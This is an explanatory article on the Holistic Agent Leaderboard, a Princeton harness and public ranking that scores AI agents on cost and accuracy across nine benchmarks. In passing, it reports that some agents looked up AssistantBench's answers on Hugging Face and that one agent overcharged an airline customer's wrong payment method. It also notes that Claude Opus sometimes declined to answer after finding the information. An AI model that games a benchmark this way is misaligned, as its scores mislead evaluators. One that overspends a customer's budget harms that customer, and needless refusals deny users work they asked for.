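# The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: how its evaluation harness and public rankings work

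## What the leaderboard is and why it was built

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents and the open-source software that produces its scores. A research group at Princeton University runs it. The group tests agents on nine sets of tasks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and publishes each agent's running cost alongside the share of tasks it got right. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the main account of the project, appeared as a preprint in October 2025 (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) and in revised form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026).

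An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act through tools over many steps. For example, a user might report that a program's date function returns the wrong month by filing an "issue" on GitHub, a site where developers store code and track faults. A language model alone can only reply with text, but an agent can open the project's files, find the function, edit a line, run the code, read the error message and try again. Everything in the agent apart from the model (the prompts, the tools and the logic that determines what happens after each step) is called the scaffold. SWE-Agent, for example, is a scaffold that gives a model a special command line for editing code. The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. On a set of 50 GitHub issues, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, fixed 54% inside SWE-Agent and 6% inside a general-purpose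 scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues wrote.

A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For GitHub issues, the rule might be that the repaired code must pass certain tests. The harness is the software that gives the tasks to an agent, runs it, records what it does and has its answers scored. A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one issue, and a run is one pass of that agent over all 50 issues. A trace is the full record of a rollout, including every call to the model or a tool. Model companies charge by the token, a unit of text, and a rollout often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, so cost becomes a concern early in evaluating agents.

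The group behind HAL is SAgE, short for Science of Agent Evaluation. The 2026 paper has 31 authors, led by Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton. Most of the others work at Princeton, seven other universities, Microsoft Research or Amazon. On Princeton University's *HAL* site, the team lists its funders as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton bodies: the AI Lab, the Language and Intelligence Initiative and the Catalysis Initiative. OpenAI and Google, which both have models in the ranking, gave the team API credits to use models that customers normally pay for.

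The team presents HAL as a third-party leaderboard, and none of the paper's authors lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, the four companies whose models the main study compares. The team has closer ties to some of the benchmarks. It created CORE-Bench, as Princeton University's *SAgE* page shows, and four of HAL's authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced Online Mind2Web.

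### The case for reporting cost

On its *About HAL* page, the team traces the project to a July 2024 paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the fact that language models are partly random. Calling a model several times and taking the majority answer, or calling it until an answer passes some check, tends to raise accuracy. The paper cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ranks by accuracy alone, anyone with a large enough budget can move up the ranking without a new idea.

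Kapoor and colleagues ran their main experiment on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. They compared three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, with much simpler baselines. All three agents run the model's code against example tests. When the code fails, they debug it, explore alternative solutions or have the model reflect on its mistake. One baseline, called "warming", just calls GPT-4 again when the code fails the example tests, up to five times, while raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) from 0 to 0.5. The researchers ran every agent five times and averaged the results.

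LATS with GPT-4 solved 88.0% of the problems for $134.50 for the whole set. Warming solved 93.2% for $2.45. GPT-4 without an agent solved 89.6% for $1.93, a slightly higher average than LATS, though the ranges over the five runs overlap. LDB with GPT-4, the most accurate published agent configuration, solved 93.3% for $6.36, but its lead over warming was not statistically significant. None of the three papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a headline figure, so their readers could not notice a fifty-fold difference in price.

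Kapoor and colleagues allow that planning and reflection may prove useful on harder programming tasks than HumanEval's. Retrying also works well on HumanEval because the problems come with tests that the agent can use to decide when to stop, and an agent that rebooks flights has no such signal. The experiment therefore shows only that nobody could tell whether elaborate scaffolds were useful, since the papers that proposed them had not compared them with cheap retries. That is enough to justify reporting cost alongside accuracy.

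The 2024 paper also explains why cost should be measured in dollars. Researchers comparing models for scientific purposes may prefer the number of parameters or the amount of computing power, which stay the same when prices change. But a company choosing an agent for a product needs to know what it will pay, and these substitutes can mislead it. For example, Mistral, a French AI company, compared models by their number of active parameters. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

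When Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce published results, they also found that teams were often not running the same test. HumanEval lacks example tests for three of its problems; some teams dropped those problems, and another wrote the missing tests. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often an agent can post, so an agent fails more of the posting tasks if it gets them one after another. The developers of LATS and of STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, had both marked some wrong answers as right and removed a few tasks. Part of STeP's 35.8% accuracy also came from rules written in advance for WebArena's particular tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. Repeating runs to check such scores was expensive. With a limit of $4 per task, one run of SWE-Agent on the more than 2,000 tasks in SWE-bench could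 cost over $8,000.

Standard harnesses for language models, such as HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, already existed, but the authors judged them insufficient for agents. They called an agent evaluation framework "a ripe area for future work", and HAL is the same group's attempt to build one.

### Eight problems in three groups

The list of complaints had grown to eight by the time of the HAL paper, and three of them concern infrastructure. A benchmark could take weeks to run if the tasks ran one after another. Each benchmark also needed its own environment, such as a browser or a code repository, and Kapoor and colleagues estimated that setting up a single benchmark took up to a person-week. Updating a leaderboard then took manual effort at several stages, so many leaderboards lacked the latest models. Every hand-built step could also introduce bugs. The team built the harness to address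 these problems. It spreads tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours.

Another three problems involve missing comparisons. Evaluators seldom reported what agents cost, many leaderboards covered a single domain, and few people had tried the same model in several scaffolds. To measure the gap, Kapoor and colleagues collected earlier evaluations of the models and benchmarks in their study. They found that only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the listed models run with the same scaffold. Judging by the evaluations they list, the two are GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of GitHub issues. They found no earlier results for any of the models on AssistantBench.

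HAL is itself the official leaderboard for CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, so a lack of outside results there is weaker evidence. The problem is clearer on GAIA, where dozens of teams had submitted results with GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all using their own scaffolds, and 19 of the GPT-4.1 submissions had no description beyond the word "test". When one of these agents beats another, a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model or the scaffold.

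Better infrastructure and more comparisons would not solve the last two problems, which are that an agent can get the right answer by a shortcut and can do harm on the way to a wrong one. In HAL's own rollouts, some agents working on AssistantBench found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In simulated airline bookings, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. A web benchmark typically gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. Finding such behavior requires reading the traces, and Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search them on four of the nine benchmarks.

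### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

The study varies the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. It comprises 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, and cost about $40,000 in total. The models are OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues wanted both the strongest models of the time and cheap ones. They ran o4-mini and the two Claude models at two levels of reasoning effort each, which makes twelve configurations. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team has since paused adding new ones.

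To choose the benchmarks, the authors surveyed 30 candidates and looked for tasks with high construct validity, meaning that success at the task reflects the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Thirteen of the candidates were in software engineering and nine in web assistance, but TAU-bench was the only one in customer service.

Most scaffolds in the study are task-specific, meaning they serve one benchmark or one kind of task. They come from earlier work, some of it by members of the HAL team. CORE-Agent, for instance, comes from the paper that introduced CORE-Bench. The HAL team also added a new generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools on every benchmark (web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a few more) with only small adjustments for each. The table lists the scaffolds in the main analysis.

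| Benchmark | Domain | What the agent has to do | Tasks run | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Web navigation | Carry out tasks on live websites, such as filtering a shop's products | 300 | Browser-Use; SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Web navigation | Complete time-consuming web searches of several steps | 33 | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Web navigation | Answer complex questions by search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research |
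| CORE-Bench Hard | Scientific research | Reproduce the results of a published paper from its code | 45 | CORE-Agent; generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific research | Analyze and plot scientific data | 102 | SAB Self-Debug |
| SciCode | Scientific research | Write code for scientific algorithms | 65 | SciCode Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software engineering | Fix real GitHub issues | 50 | SWE-Agent; generalist |
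| USACO | Software engineering | Solve problems from a programming olympiad | 307 | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | Handle an airline customer's requests | 50 | Generalist |

TAU-bench also has a task-specific scaffold, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard discarded that scaffold's results because the prompts contained examples from the test.

The main analysis uses 142 of the team's 186 runs. Six benchmarks with one scaffold and twelve configurations give 72 runs, while CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, with two scaffolds, give 24 each. Online Mind2Web gives 22 because the team ran the DeepSeek models in only one of its two scaffolds. On that benchmark, the team also replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, because it estimated that Opus would cost about $20,000. The remaining 44 runs belong to comparisons that the team never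 completed. For example, it tried the generalist scaffold on GAIA, but not with every model. These runs appear in the paper's appendix and on the leaderboard. The headline figure of 21,730 rollouts seems to include them, since multiplying tasks by runs gives only about 17,500 rollouts for the 142.

HAL uses reduced versions of some benchmarks, which limits what its scores can be compared with. To save money, it runs SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 of the full benchmark's 500 tasks. Each task is therefore worth two percentage points, and a gap of four or six points between agents may reflect only two or three tasks. For GAIA and AssistantBench, the team used the public test sets (165 of 450 questions and 33 of 214 tasks, respectively), while the official leaderboards score agents on private ones. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the private sets may contain a different mix of tasks. Agents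 can also look up public answers, which the team caught happening on AssistantBench. For customer service, the team kept the original TAU-bench, although a newer version corrects several known faults in its tasks and scoring.

HAL has no cybersecurity benchmark. The authors counted cybersecurity among the five major domains in which people use agents, and their 30 candidate benchmarks included two from it, CyBench and CVE-Bench. But they found a cybersecurity benchmark too difficult to integrate with the harness and left it for later work. The omission matters most to safety researchers, one of the four groups for whom the team says it built HAL. The team offers them a way to learn what agents can do on "real-world safety threats" and at what cost, and breaking into computer systems is among the most obvious of those threats.

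## How the harness runs an evaluation

The user starts an evaluation with a single command, `hal-eval`, specifying a benchmark and an agent. Before that, according to SourcePulse's *hal-harness*, a summary of the code repository's README file, the user downloads the code, installs it under Python 3.12 and enters access keys for the model companies, Hugging Face and Weave, a logging service. The README lists SWE-bench Verified, USACO, CORE-Bench, TAU-bench, SciCode, AssistantBench and ScienceAgentBench among the supported benchmarks. It also lists AppWorld and CollaborativeAgentBench, which do not appear in the public ranking. Some benchmarks have extra requirements. For example, the user has to decrypt some of CORE-Bench's files, and SWE-bench Verified Mini does not run on Macs with Apple's M chips.

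Kapoor and colleagues describe what the harness then does with each task. For a GitHub issue about a faulty date function, the steps are as follows:

1. The harness loads the task from the benchmark, including the text of the issue, the files the agent will need and any time limit.
2. It creates an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, and copies the agent's code and the task's files into it.
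3. It calls the agent. The agent reads the issue, edits the code and tests it, while Weave records every call to a model or a tool.
4. If the benchmark sets a time limit and the agent exceeds it, the harness stops the agent.
5. The harness copies the agent's answer (here, the changed lines of code) and its logs back to the harness's own directory.
6. The benchmark's scoring code checks the answer, in this case by running the project's tests.
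7. The harness deletes the environment, so that nobody pays for an idle machine.
8. After the last task, the harness adds up accuracy and cost and uploads the results for the leaderboard. It also encrypts the traces and uploads them to Hugging Face.

Scoring takes place outside the agent's environment, which makes it harder for an agent with command-line access to find the reference answers on its own machine. The separation also helps avoid software conflicts, because benchmarks often depend on old versions of libraries that can conflict with the versions an agent needs.

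### The contract between agent and benchmark

To work with the harness, an agent needs a Python function named `run` that takes in tasks and returns answers. Kapoor and colleagues write this contract as `run(input, **kwargs) → dict`. A `dict`, or dictionary, is a list of labeled entries, and `**kwargs` stands for any further settings, such as the model to use. A minimal agent for GitHub issues might look like this, with made-up names inside the function:

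```python
def run(input, **kwargs):
    answers = {}
    for task_id, task in input.items():
        answers[task_id] = fix_issue(task["description"],
                                     model=kwargs["model_name"])
    return answers
```

Everything that determines how well the agent performs is inside `fix_issue`, which could be one call to a model or a scaffold of several thousand lines that plans, searches and retries. The benchmark's code receives only a dictionary that pairs each task's identifier with an answer, so a developer who has built a scaffold elsewhere can wrap it in a short `run` function without changing the benchmark. Without this common interface, trying one scaffold on five benchmarks would require connecting it to five different sets of evaluation code.

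The team's descriptions differ on how much work the wrapping takes. On the *About HAL* page, the team promises evaluation "without requiring any changes to the agent code", while in the paper it describes "light-weight modifications". The paper's description is closer to what the team did. Many scaffolds supported only particular models, so the team rewrote the parts that call a model. It also changed scaffolds that could fail without reporting an error.

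The contract also leaves open what an answer should contain. Under AssistantBench's instructions, an agent that cannot find the information should return a blank answer. Browser-Use, the scaffold that HAL runs on this benchmark, prompts the model to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were giving up, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an attempted answer. This lowered the agent's accuracy even though the scaffold and the benchmark both met the contract.

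### The generalist scaffold

HAL's own generalist scaffold depends on the contract more than other scaffolds do, because it has to work on benchmarks with little in common. The team built it on smolagents, an open-source agent library from Hugging Face, using an agent type that acts by writing short pieces of Python. The agent makes a plan, returns to it every four steps, and can take at most 200 steps on a task.

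The agent has search, browser, Python and file-editing tools, along with a command line, a text inspector and a second model that answers questions about images. The adjustments for each benchmark may include answer-format instructions or code that sets up the working environment. The 200-step limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it only loosely limits spending because a single step can involve a very long prompt.

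### Where the tasks run

A user can run the agent in three kinds of environment. The simplest is the user's own computer, with no isolation. Kapoor and colleagues intend this for development, when a programmer wants to test changes immediately. However, an agent with command-line access can delete the user's files by mistake.

The second option, Docker, runs each task in a container, a closed-off set of files and programs that shares the core of the host's operating system. Every container starts with the same library versions, which makes results easier to reproduce. The third option is Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where each task gets a virtual machine that works like a separate computer. The harness can create hundreds of these machines, some with graphics processors for tasks that need them. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the management software from scratch because they found nothing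 suitable. All three options use the same interface, so a developer can test an agent on a laptop and then run it in the cloud without rewriting it.

The harness uses a semaphore, a counter of free slots, to limit how many tasks run at once. If the limit is 100, the first 100 tasks each take a slot and the rest wait. When a task finishes, it frees its slot and a waiting task starts.

Running rollouts in parallel can shorten an evaluation from days to hours. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for each issue in SWE-bench Verified Mini. One run of 50 issues, done one after another, would take about 17 hours. The main study made 24 runs on this benchmark, a total of 1,200 rollouts, which would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. With 100 machines, the same rollouts would take 12 rounds of 20 minutes, or four hours, plus the time needed to start the machines. Real tasks vary in length, and the whole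 set cannot finish before its longest rollout does. The models would cost about the same either way, because the agents make the same calls.

Model companies also limit how many tasks can run in parallel by capping how fast a customer can send requests, and some cap spending too. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, while HAL's study cost about $40,000 across all providers. Evaluators who reach such limits have to negotiate an exception or go back to running tasks one at a time.

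Running agents side by side also distorts latency, the time an agent takes to finish a task. An agent may spend a minute waiting because 99 others are using the same account, a delay that wouldn't occur if it ran alone. Virtual machine start-up, network traffic and load on the provider's servers add further variation. Kapoor and colleagues have timing data but do not consider them reliable enough to defend. Getting reliable figures would mean running the tasks serially, which would take weeks again, so they plan to time only a small sample this way. The leaderboard's tables have no column for speed, a serious gap for anyone choosing an agent that has to respond while a customer waits.

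### Recording calls and switching models

When a hundred agents are running, the harness uses Weave, an open-source monitoring tool from Weights & Biases, to match thousands of model calls to the right tasks. The harness gives Weave an identifier for the run at the start, then attaches the task's identifier to each call. Weave records the call's settings, the tools the agent used and the number of tokens, from which HAL calculates the cost. Weave works with the standard libraries of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so developers do not have to add logging code to every part of a scaffold.

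LiteLLM, another open-source library, lets a scaffold send every request in the same format and translates it into the one each model company expects. OpenAI and Anthropic use different formats, so a scaffold written for one would otherwise not work with the other. With LiteLLM, a researcher can replace GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.1 by changing the model name, which makes it practical to run twelve model configurations in one scaffold.

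Both tools caused problems. A bug in Weave took months to fix, even though the HAL team was in direct contact with its engineers. LiteLLM allowed reasoning settings for an OpenAI model only if the model's name matched the pattern of the o-series, such as o3. GPT-5 did not match, so its reasoning settings were unavailable until the library was updated. HAL also still calls OpenAI's models through an older interface. Kapoor and colleagues say the newer one can handle structured output better on some tasks, so the scores of OpenAI's models may be slightly too low.

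### Where standardization breaks down

The harness can give every agent the same tasks and the same kind of machine, but it cannot control the companies that serve the models. Some failures caused by these services look like weak performance. If an agent reaches a rate limit and neither retries nor reports the error, it returns nothing useful, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page lists one agent with DeepSeek R1 that solved none of the 50 issues and spent $4.16, about eight cents per issue. Another agent with the same model spent $146.71. The cheaper agent may have given up early, or something may have broken, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

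A provider can also change the model without changing its name. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version, R1 0528, at the same address on the day the new version was released. This may have affected HAL, whose AssistantBench table dates DeepSeek R1 to May 2025, the month of the new version, while its SWE-bench Verified Mini table dates it to January. "DeepSeek R1" in the study's comparisons therefore seems to cover two versions, and the change could partly explain any difference between its results on those two benchmarks.

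OpenRouter passes requests on to other providers, which often compress a model by storing its numerical weights less precisely, a technique known as quantization. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. Under its default settings, OpenRouter could send one call to a copy with 8-bit weights and the next to a copy with 4-bit weights without telling the user. Two agents that appear to use the same model could then get different scores, and even two steps of one rollout could use different copies.

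Other changes stop agents from working at all. Many scaffolds used a setting called `stop`, which makes a model end its reply when it produces a certain piece of text. OpenAI removed the setting for o3 and o4-mini, which broke those scaffolds. Developers had to change their code before they could test the new models, so a comparison between an old and a new model may also compare two versions of the scaffold. Evaluators also need old versions of software libraries to reproduce old results, but new models often require new versions. They can upgrade and risk changing the agent's behavior, or patch the old libraries by hand, which makes the code harder to maintain.

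Even when everything works, reasoning settings make it hard to compare OpenAI's models with others. HAL defines low, medium and high reasoning as budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for other companies' models, but OpenAI does not disclose what its own levels mean. Because the budget for Claude Opus 4.1 is known, it is informative to compare that model with and without high reasoning. Running Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini both on high is a much weaker test of the two under equal conditions, since one may be doing several times as much reasoning as the other.

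Kapoor and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these problems, most of which no harness could solve alone. Because of these problems, a HAL score applies to a model as one provider served it at one time, run through one version of a scaffold. Someone who repeats the evaluation a year later with the same command may be testing a different system.

### Inspect and Harbor

HAL is one of several frameworks for running agents on benchmarks. Inspect, an established alternative from the UK AI Security Institute, has isolated environments, parallel execution and a trace viewer. Its companion collection of ready-made evaluations, Inspect Evals, includes CORE-Bench. Like HAL, Inspect can start an evaluation with one line. For example, `inspect eval inspect_evals/core_bench --model openai/gpt-5-nano` runs CORE-Bench on one of OpenAI's small models.

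A table in the HAL paper compares HAL with Inspect and five other frameworks and leaderboards on five features. HAL gets a "yes" for all five. Inspect gets a "yes" for covering several domains, "limited" for log analysis and parallel execution, and "no" for comparing costs and for analyzing results across models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. The table dates from 2025, and HAL's developers chose the features, which closely match the problems they had set out to solve.

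The table also mixes what software can do with what its users have published. A researcher can use Inspect to run several models in several scaffolds and compare the results. The HAL paper's own list of earlier evaluations includes a study by Shanghai AI Lab that ran three models in an Inspect scaffold on both GAIA and USACO. HAL's "yes" for log analysis likewise reflects the team's use of Docent, a separate tool, to search the traces. The table is better evidence that the HAL team had carried out an unusually broad study than that its harness could do things Inspect could not. Parallel execution is the exception, since HAL's software itself manages hundreds of cloud machines.

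The table doesn't include Harbor, a newer framework from the Laude Institute, which also created Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. HAL puts each benchmark's data and scoring code behind a common interface, whereas Harbor standardizes the task format. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes a task as a folder containing an instruction for the agent, a recipe for building its container, a test script and, optionally, a reference solution. The test script can be in any programming language but must write the score to a particular file. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* tells developers to identify these parts for each task before they write any code to convert an existing benchmark.

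Quesma moved CompileBench, its test of whether agents can compile open-source programs, from Go, Rust, Python and shell scripts to Harbor. The team reports that the move went smoothly and removed a large amount of code. This is one satisfied user's account, and CompileBench probably suited the format well because its tasks already consisted of building software on a command line. A benchmark on live websites, such as Online Mind2Web, would gain less from a container because the most important part of its environment, the websites, is outside the container.

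Harbor is otherwise similar to HAL. It also runs tasks in Docker by default, can send them to cloud services and uses LiteLLM to reach many model companies. The `--n-concurrent` setting, shown in the example command on LiteLLM's *Harbor* page, controls how many tasks run at once. Harbor has built-in support for commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but these agents limit which comparisons are possible. Quesma notes, for instance, that a user cannot simply run Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside Claude Code.

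That restriction matters because a common scaffold may not show each model at its best. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds (it calls them harnesses), cites a finding from the AgencyBench benchmark that proprietary models perform best in their own companies' agent software. An evaluator can run every model in the same scaffold to isolate the effect of the model, or run each in the software designed for it to measure its best performance. HAL's `run` contract allows both, but its main study did the first, so its scores may understate the performance customers could get with those companies' own software.

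## How cost is measured and weighed against accuracy

Model companies charge one price for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and usually a higher price for output tokens, which the model writes. HAL applies both prices to the token counts for every call and adds up the results:

cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The total covers only the model companies' charges, so it leaves out virtual machines and the time people spend maintaining the agent. Kapoor and colleagues used September 2025 prices. The last column of the table shows what a hypothetical run with 10 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens would cost at those prices.

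| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cost of the imaginary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.00 | 75.00 | $187.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 | $37.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.00 | 7.00 | $33.50 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 2.00 | 8.00 | $24.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 | $17.50 |
| o4-mini | 1.10 | 4.40 | $13.20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | $13.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 | 0.40 | $1.20 |

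For Claude Opus 4.1, the calculation is 10 × $15 + 0.5 × $75 = $187.50. The same tokens cost about a tenth as much with GPT-5 and less than a hundredth as much with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task, so token prices alone are not enough to predict an agent's cost.

### Cached prompts and changing prices

Input tokens pile up quickly because an agent usually sends its whole history with each call. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the 50th call has 50,000 input tokens and the 50 calls together have about 1.3 million, although only 50,000 of those are new. Many model companies therefore offer caching, in which they store the part of the prompt they have already processed and charge less for reading it again.

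HAL's published costs leave out this discount. SWE-Agent uses caching, but Kapoor and colleagues charged its cached tokens at full price and promised a correction in a later update. Another appendix of the same paper, however, describes accounting software that applies cache discounts. The site's *CORE-Bench Hard* page still has a notice that costs ignore caching, so the public figures probably still omit the discount. If 8 million of the input tokens in the imaginary run came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, the bill for Claude Opus 4.1 would fall from $187.50 to $79.50. Agents that take many steps save the most from caching, so HAL makes them look too expensive compared with agents that make only a few calls.

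Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, and Claude Opus 4.5 costs a third as much per token as Opus 4.1, according to the site's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. An older copy of the site's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists the generalist scaffold with DeepSeek V3 at 36.4% for $4.97, cheaper and more accurate than the same scaffold with Gemini 2.0 Flash (32.7% for $7.80). In the paper, the DeepSeek agent has the same score but costs $29.27, almost four times as much as the Gemini agent.

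HAL's dollar figures are well out of date. Its best agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning, solved 72% of the issues for about $9.28 each. In September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* ranking from Vals AI, another evaluator, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, for $1.29 per issue. Vals AI used a different scaffold, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how far costs have fallen.

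Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of tokens, and readers can enter their own prices on the site to recalculate costs. Token counts are imperfect too, because the plots add input and output tokens together even though an output token from GPT-5 costs eight times as much as an input token. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens is not the same amount of text for every model.

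### The cost-accuracy frontier

HAL draws a frontier that shows the highest accuracy available at each level of spending. An agent is off the frontier if another agent is both cheaper and more accurate. The frontier also includes random mixtures of agents. If a company sends each task to agent A with a probability of 30% and otherwise to agent B, its expected cost and accuracy are weighted averages of the two agents' figures. On a chart of accuracy against cost, the mixture therefore lies on the straight line between A and B.

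Let cᵢ be the cost of agent i for the whole benchmark, aᵢ its accuracy and wᵢ the share of tasks it receives. The best accuracy for a budget b is then:

F(b) = the maximum of Σ wᵢaᵢ, where Σ wᵢcᵢ ≤ b, Σ wᵢ ≤ 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

The shares can add up to less than 1 because the company can leave some tasks undone. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues include the origin of the chart, which represents using no agent, with zero cost and zero accuracy. The frontier is the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the origin and all the agents.

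CORE-Bench Hard shows what difference the mixtures make. As the site's *CORE-Agent* page shows, CORE-Agent with DeepSeek V3.1 scored 20.00% for $12.55. Claude Code scored 77.78% with Claude Opus 4.5 for $87.16 and 62.22% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for $68.33. No single agent is both cheaper and better than the one with Sonnet 4.5. But a company could also spend $68.33 by mixing the other two:

- Share of tasks for Opus 4.5: (68.33 − 12.55) / (87.16 − 12.55) ≈ 74.8%
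- Accuracy of the mixture: 0.748 × 77.78% + 0.252 × 20.00% ≈ 63.2%

The mixture beats Sonnet 4.5 by one percentage point, so the site's *Claude Code* page lists Opus 4.5 as on the frontier and Sonnet 4.5 as off it. Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 of the 45 tasks, and solving one more would have put it on the frontier. The mixture is also an odd choice in practice, since it would send a quarter of the tasks to an agent that fails four times out of five. For a company that has $70 to spend and wants to maintain only one agent, Sonnet 4.5 is the better choice.

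Including the origin also helps very cheap models, because the agent with the most accuracy per dollar is then always on the frontier, however rarely it succeeds. In the main study, Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for SciCode after solving one of 65 problems for $5.23. Few people would want to use an agent that solves so few problems, even if it is good value in a narrow sense.

### What the 2025 study found

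In the main study, the most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, where CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest accuracy, 51.1%, for $412. The most expensive single run on that benchmark, the same agent with high reasoning, was off the frontier because it cost $510 and scored 42.2%. The gap was widest on AssistantBench, where Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning scored 13.8% for $780 and o3 scored 38.8% for $15. Opus's score there may be low partly because the benchmark instructs agents not to guess, and Opus sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information.

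Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low reasoning in four each, and DeepSeek R1 in none. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also measured how far each model was from the frontier, using a logarithmic scale for cost. By this measure, o4-mini at high reasoning was closer on average than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was on the frontier more often.

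The results change when agents are compared by tokens used instead of dollars spent. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks where the team ran it, but on the dollar frontier in only one. Its poor showing on cost is therefore partly due to Anthropic's prices, which have since fallen. On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

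The average cost of a run ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to $452 on Online Mind2Web. The number of tasks explains part of this range. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and cost about $1.50 per task, while SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks and cost about $6.50 per task.

The Online Mind2Web figures are provisional. In a notice dated October 5, 2026, on the site's *Online Mind2Web* page, the team reported that its software had counted some model responses twice. This exactly doubled the costs and token counts of some models but not others. The team has not yet recalculated the figures, and the notice does not list the affected models. The $452 average is probably too high as well.

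### Matching scaffolds to models

Online Mind2Web is still useful for comparing scaffolds, because the team ran nearly every model in two of them. SeeAct works from screenshots of web pages, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% for $171 | 32% for $736 |
| o3 | 39% for $259 | 29% for $372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% for $271 | 36% for $237 |
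| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% for $246 | 40% for $1,577 |

Neither Browser-Use nor SeeAct is the better scaffold for every model. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception in their results, so the conclusion about OpenAI's models holds only for its reasoning models. *SWE-Effi* (2025) found a similar interaction between scaffold and model in software engineering. It scored agents on their effectiveness within a limited token budget, and SWE-Agent got 21.8% with the open model Qwen3-32B but did far worse with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

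To show how much scaffolds matter for cost, Kapoor and colleagues compare Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 ($1,577) and SeeAct with GPT-5 ($171). The first costs nine times as much and is two points less accurate, but it differs from the second in both model and scaffold. Moving GPT-5 from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplies the cost by 4.3, and then replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 multiplies it by another 2.1. Changing the model first multiplies the cost by 1.4, and then changing the scaffold multiplies it by 6.4. In either order, the scaffold accounts for most of the gap, which supports their point. The double counting probably doesn't change this. Even if it affected only GPT-5's run in Browser-Use, the corrected cost of that run would still be more than twice that of the SeeAct run.

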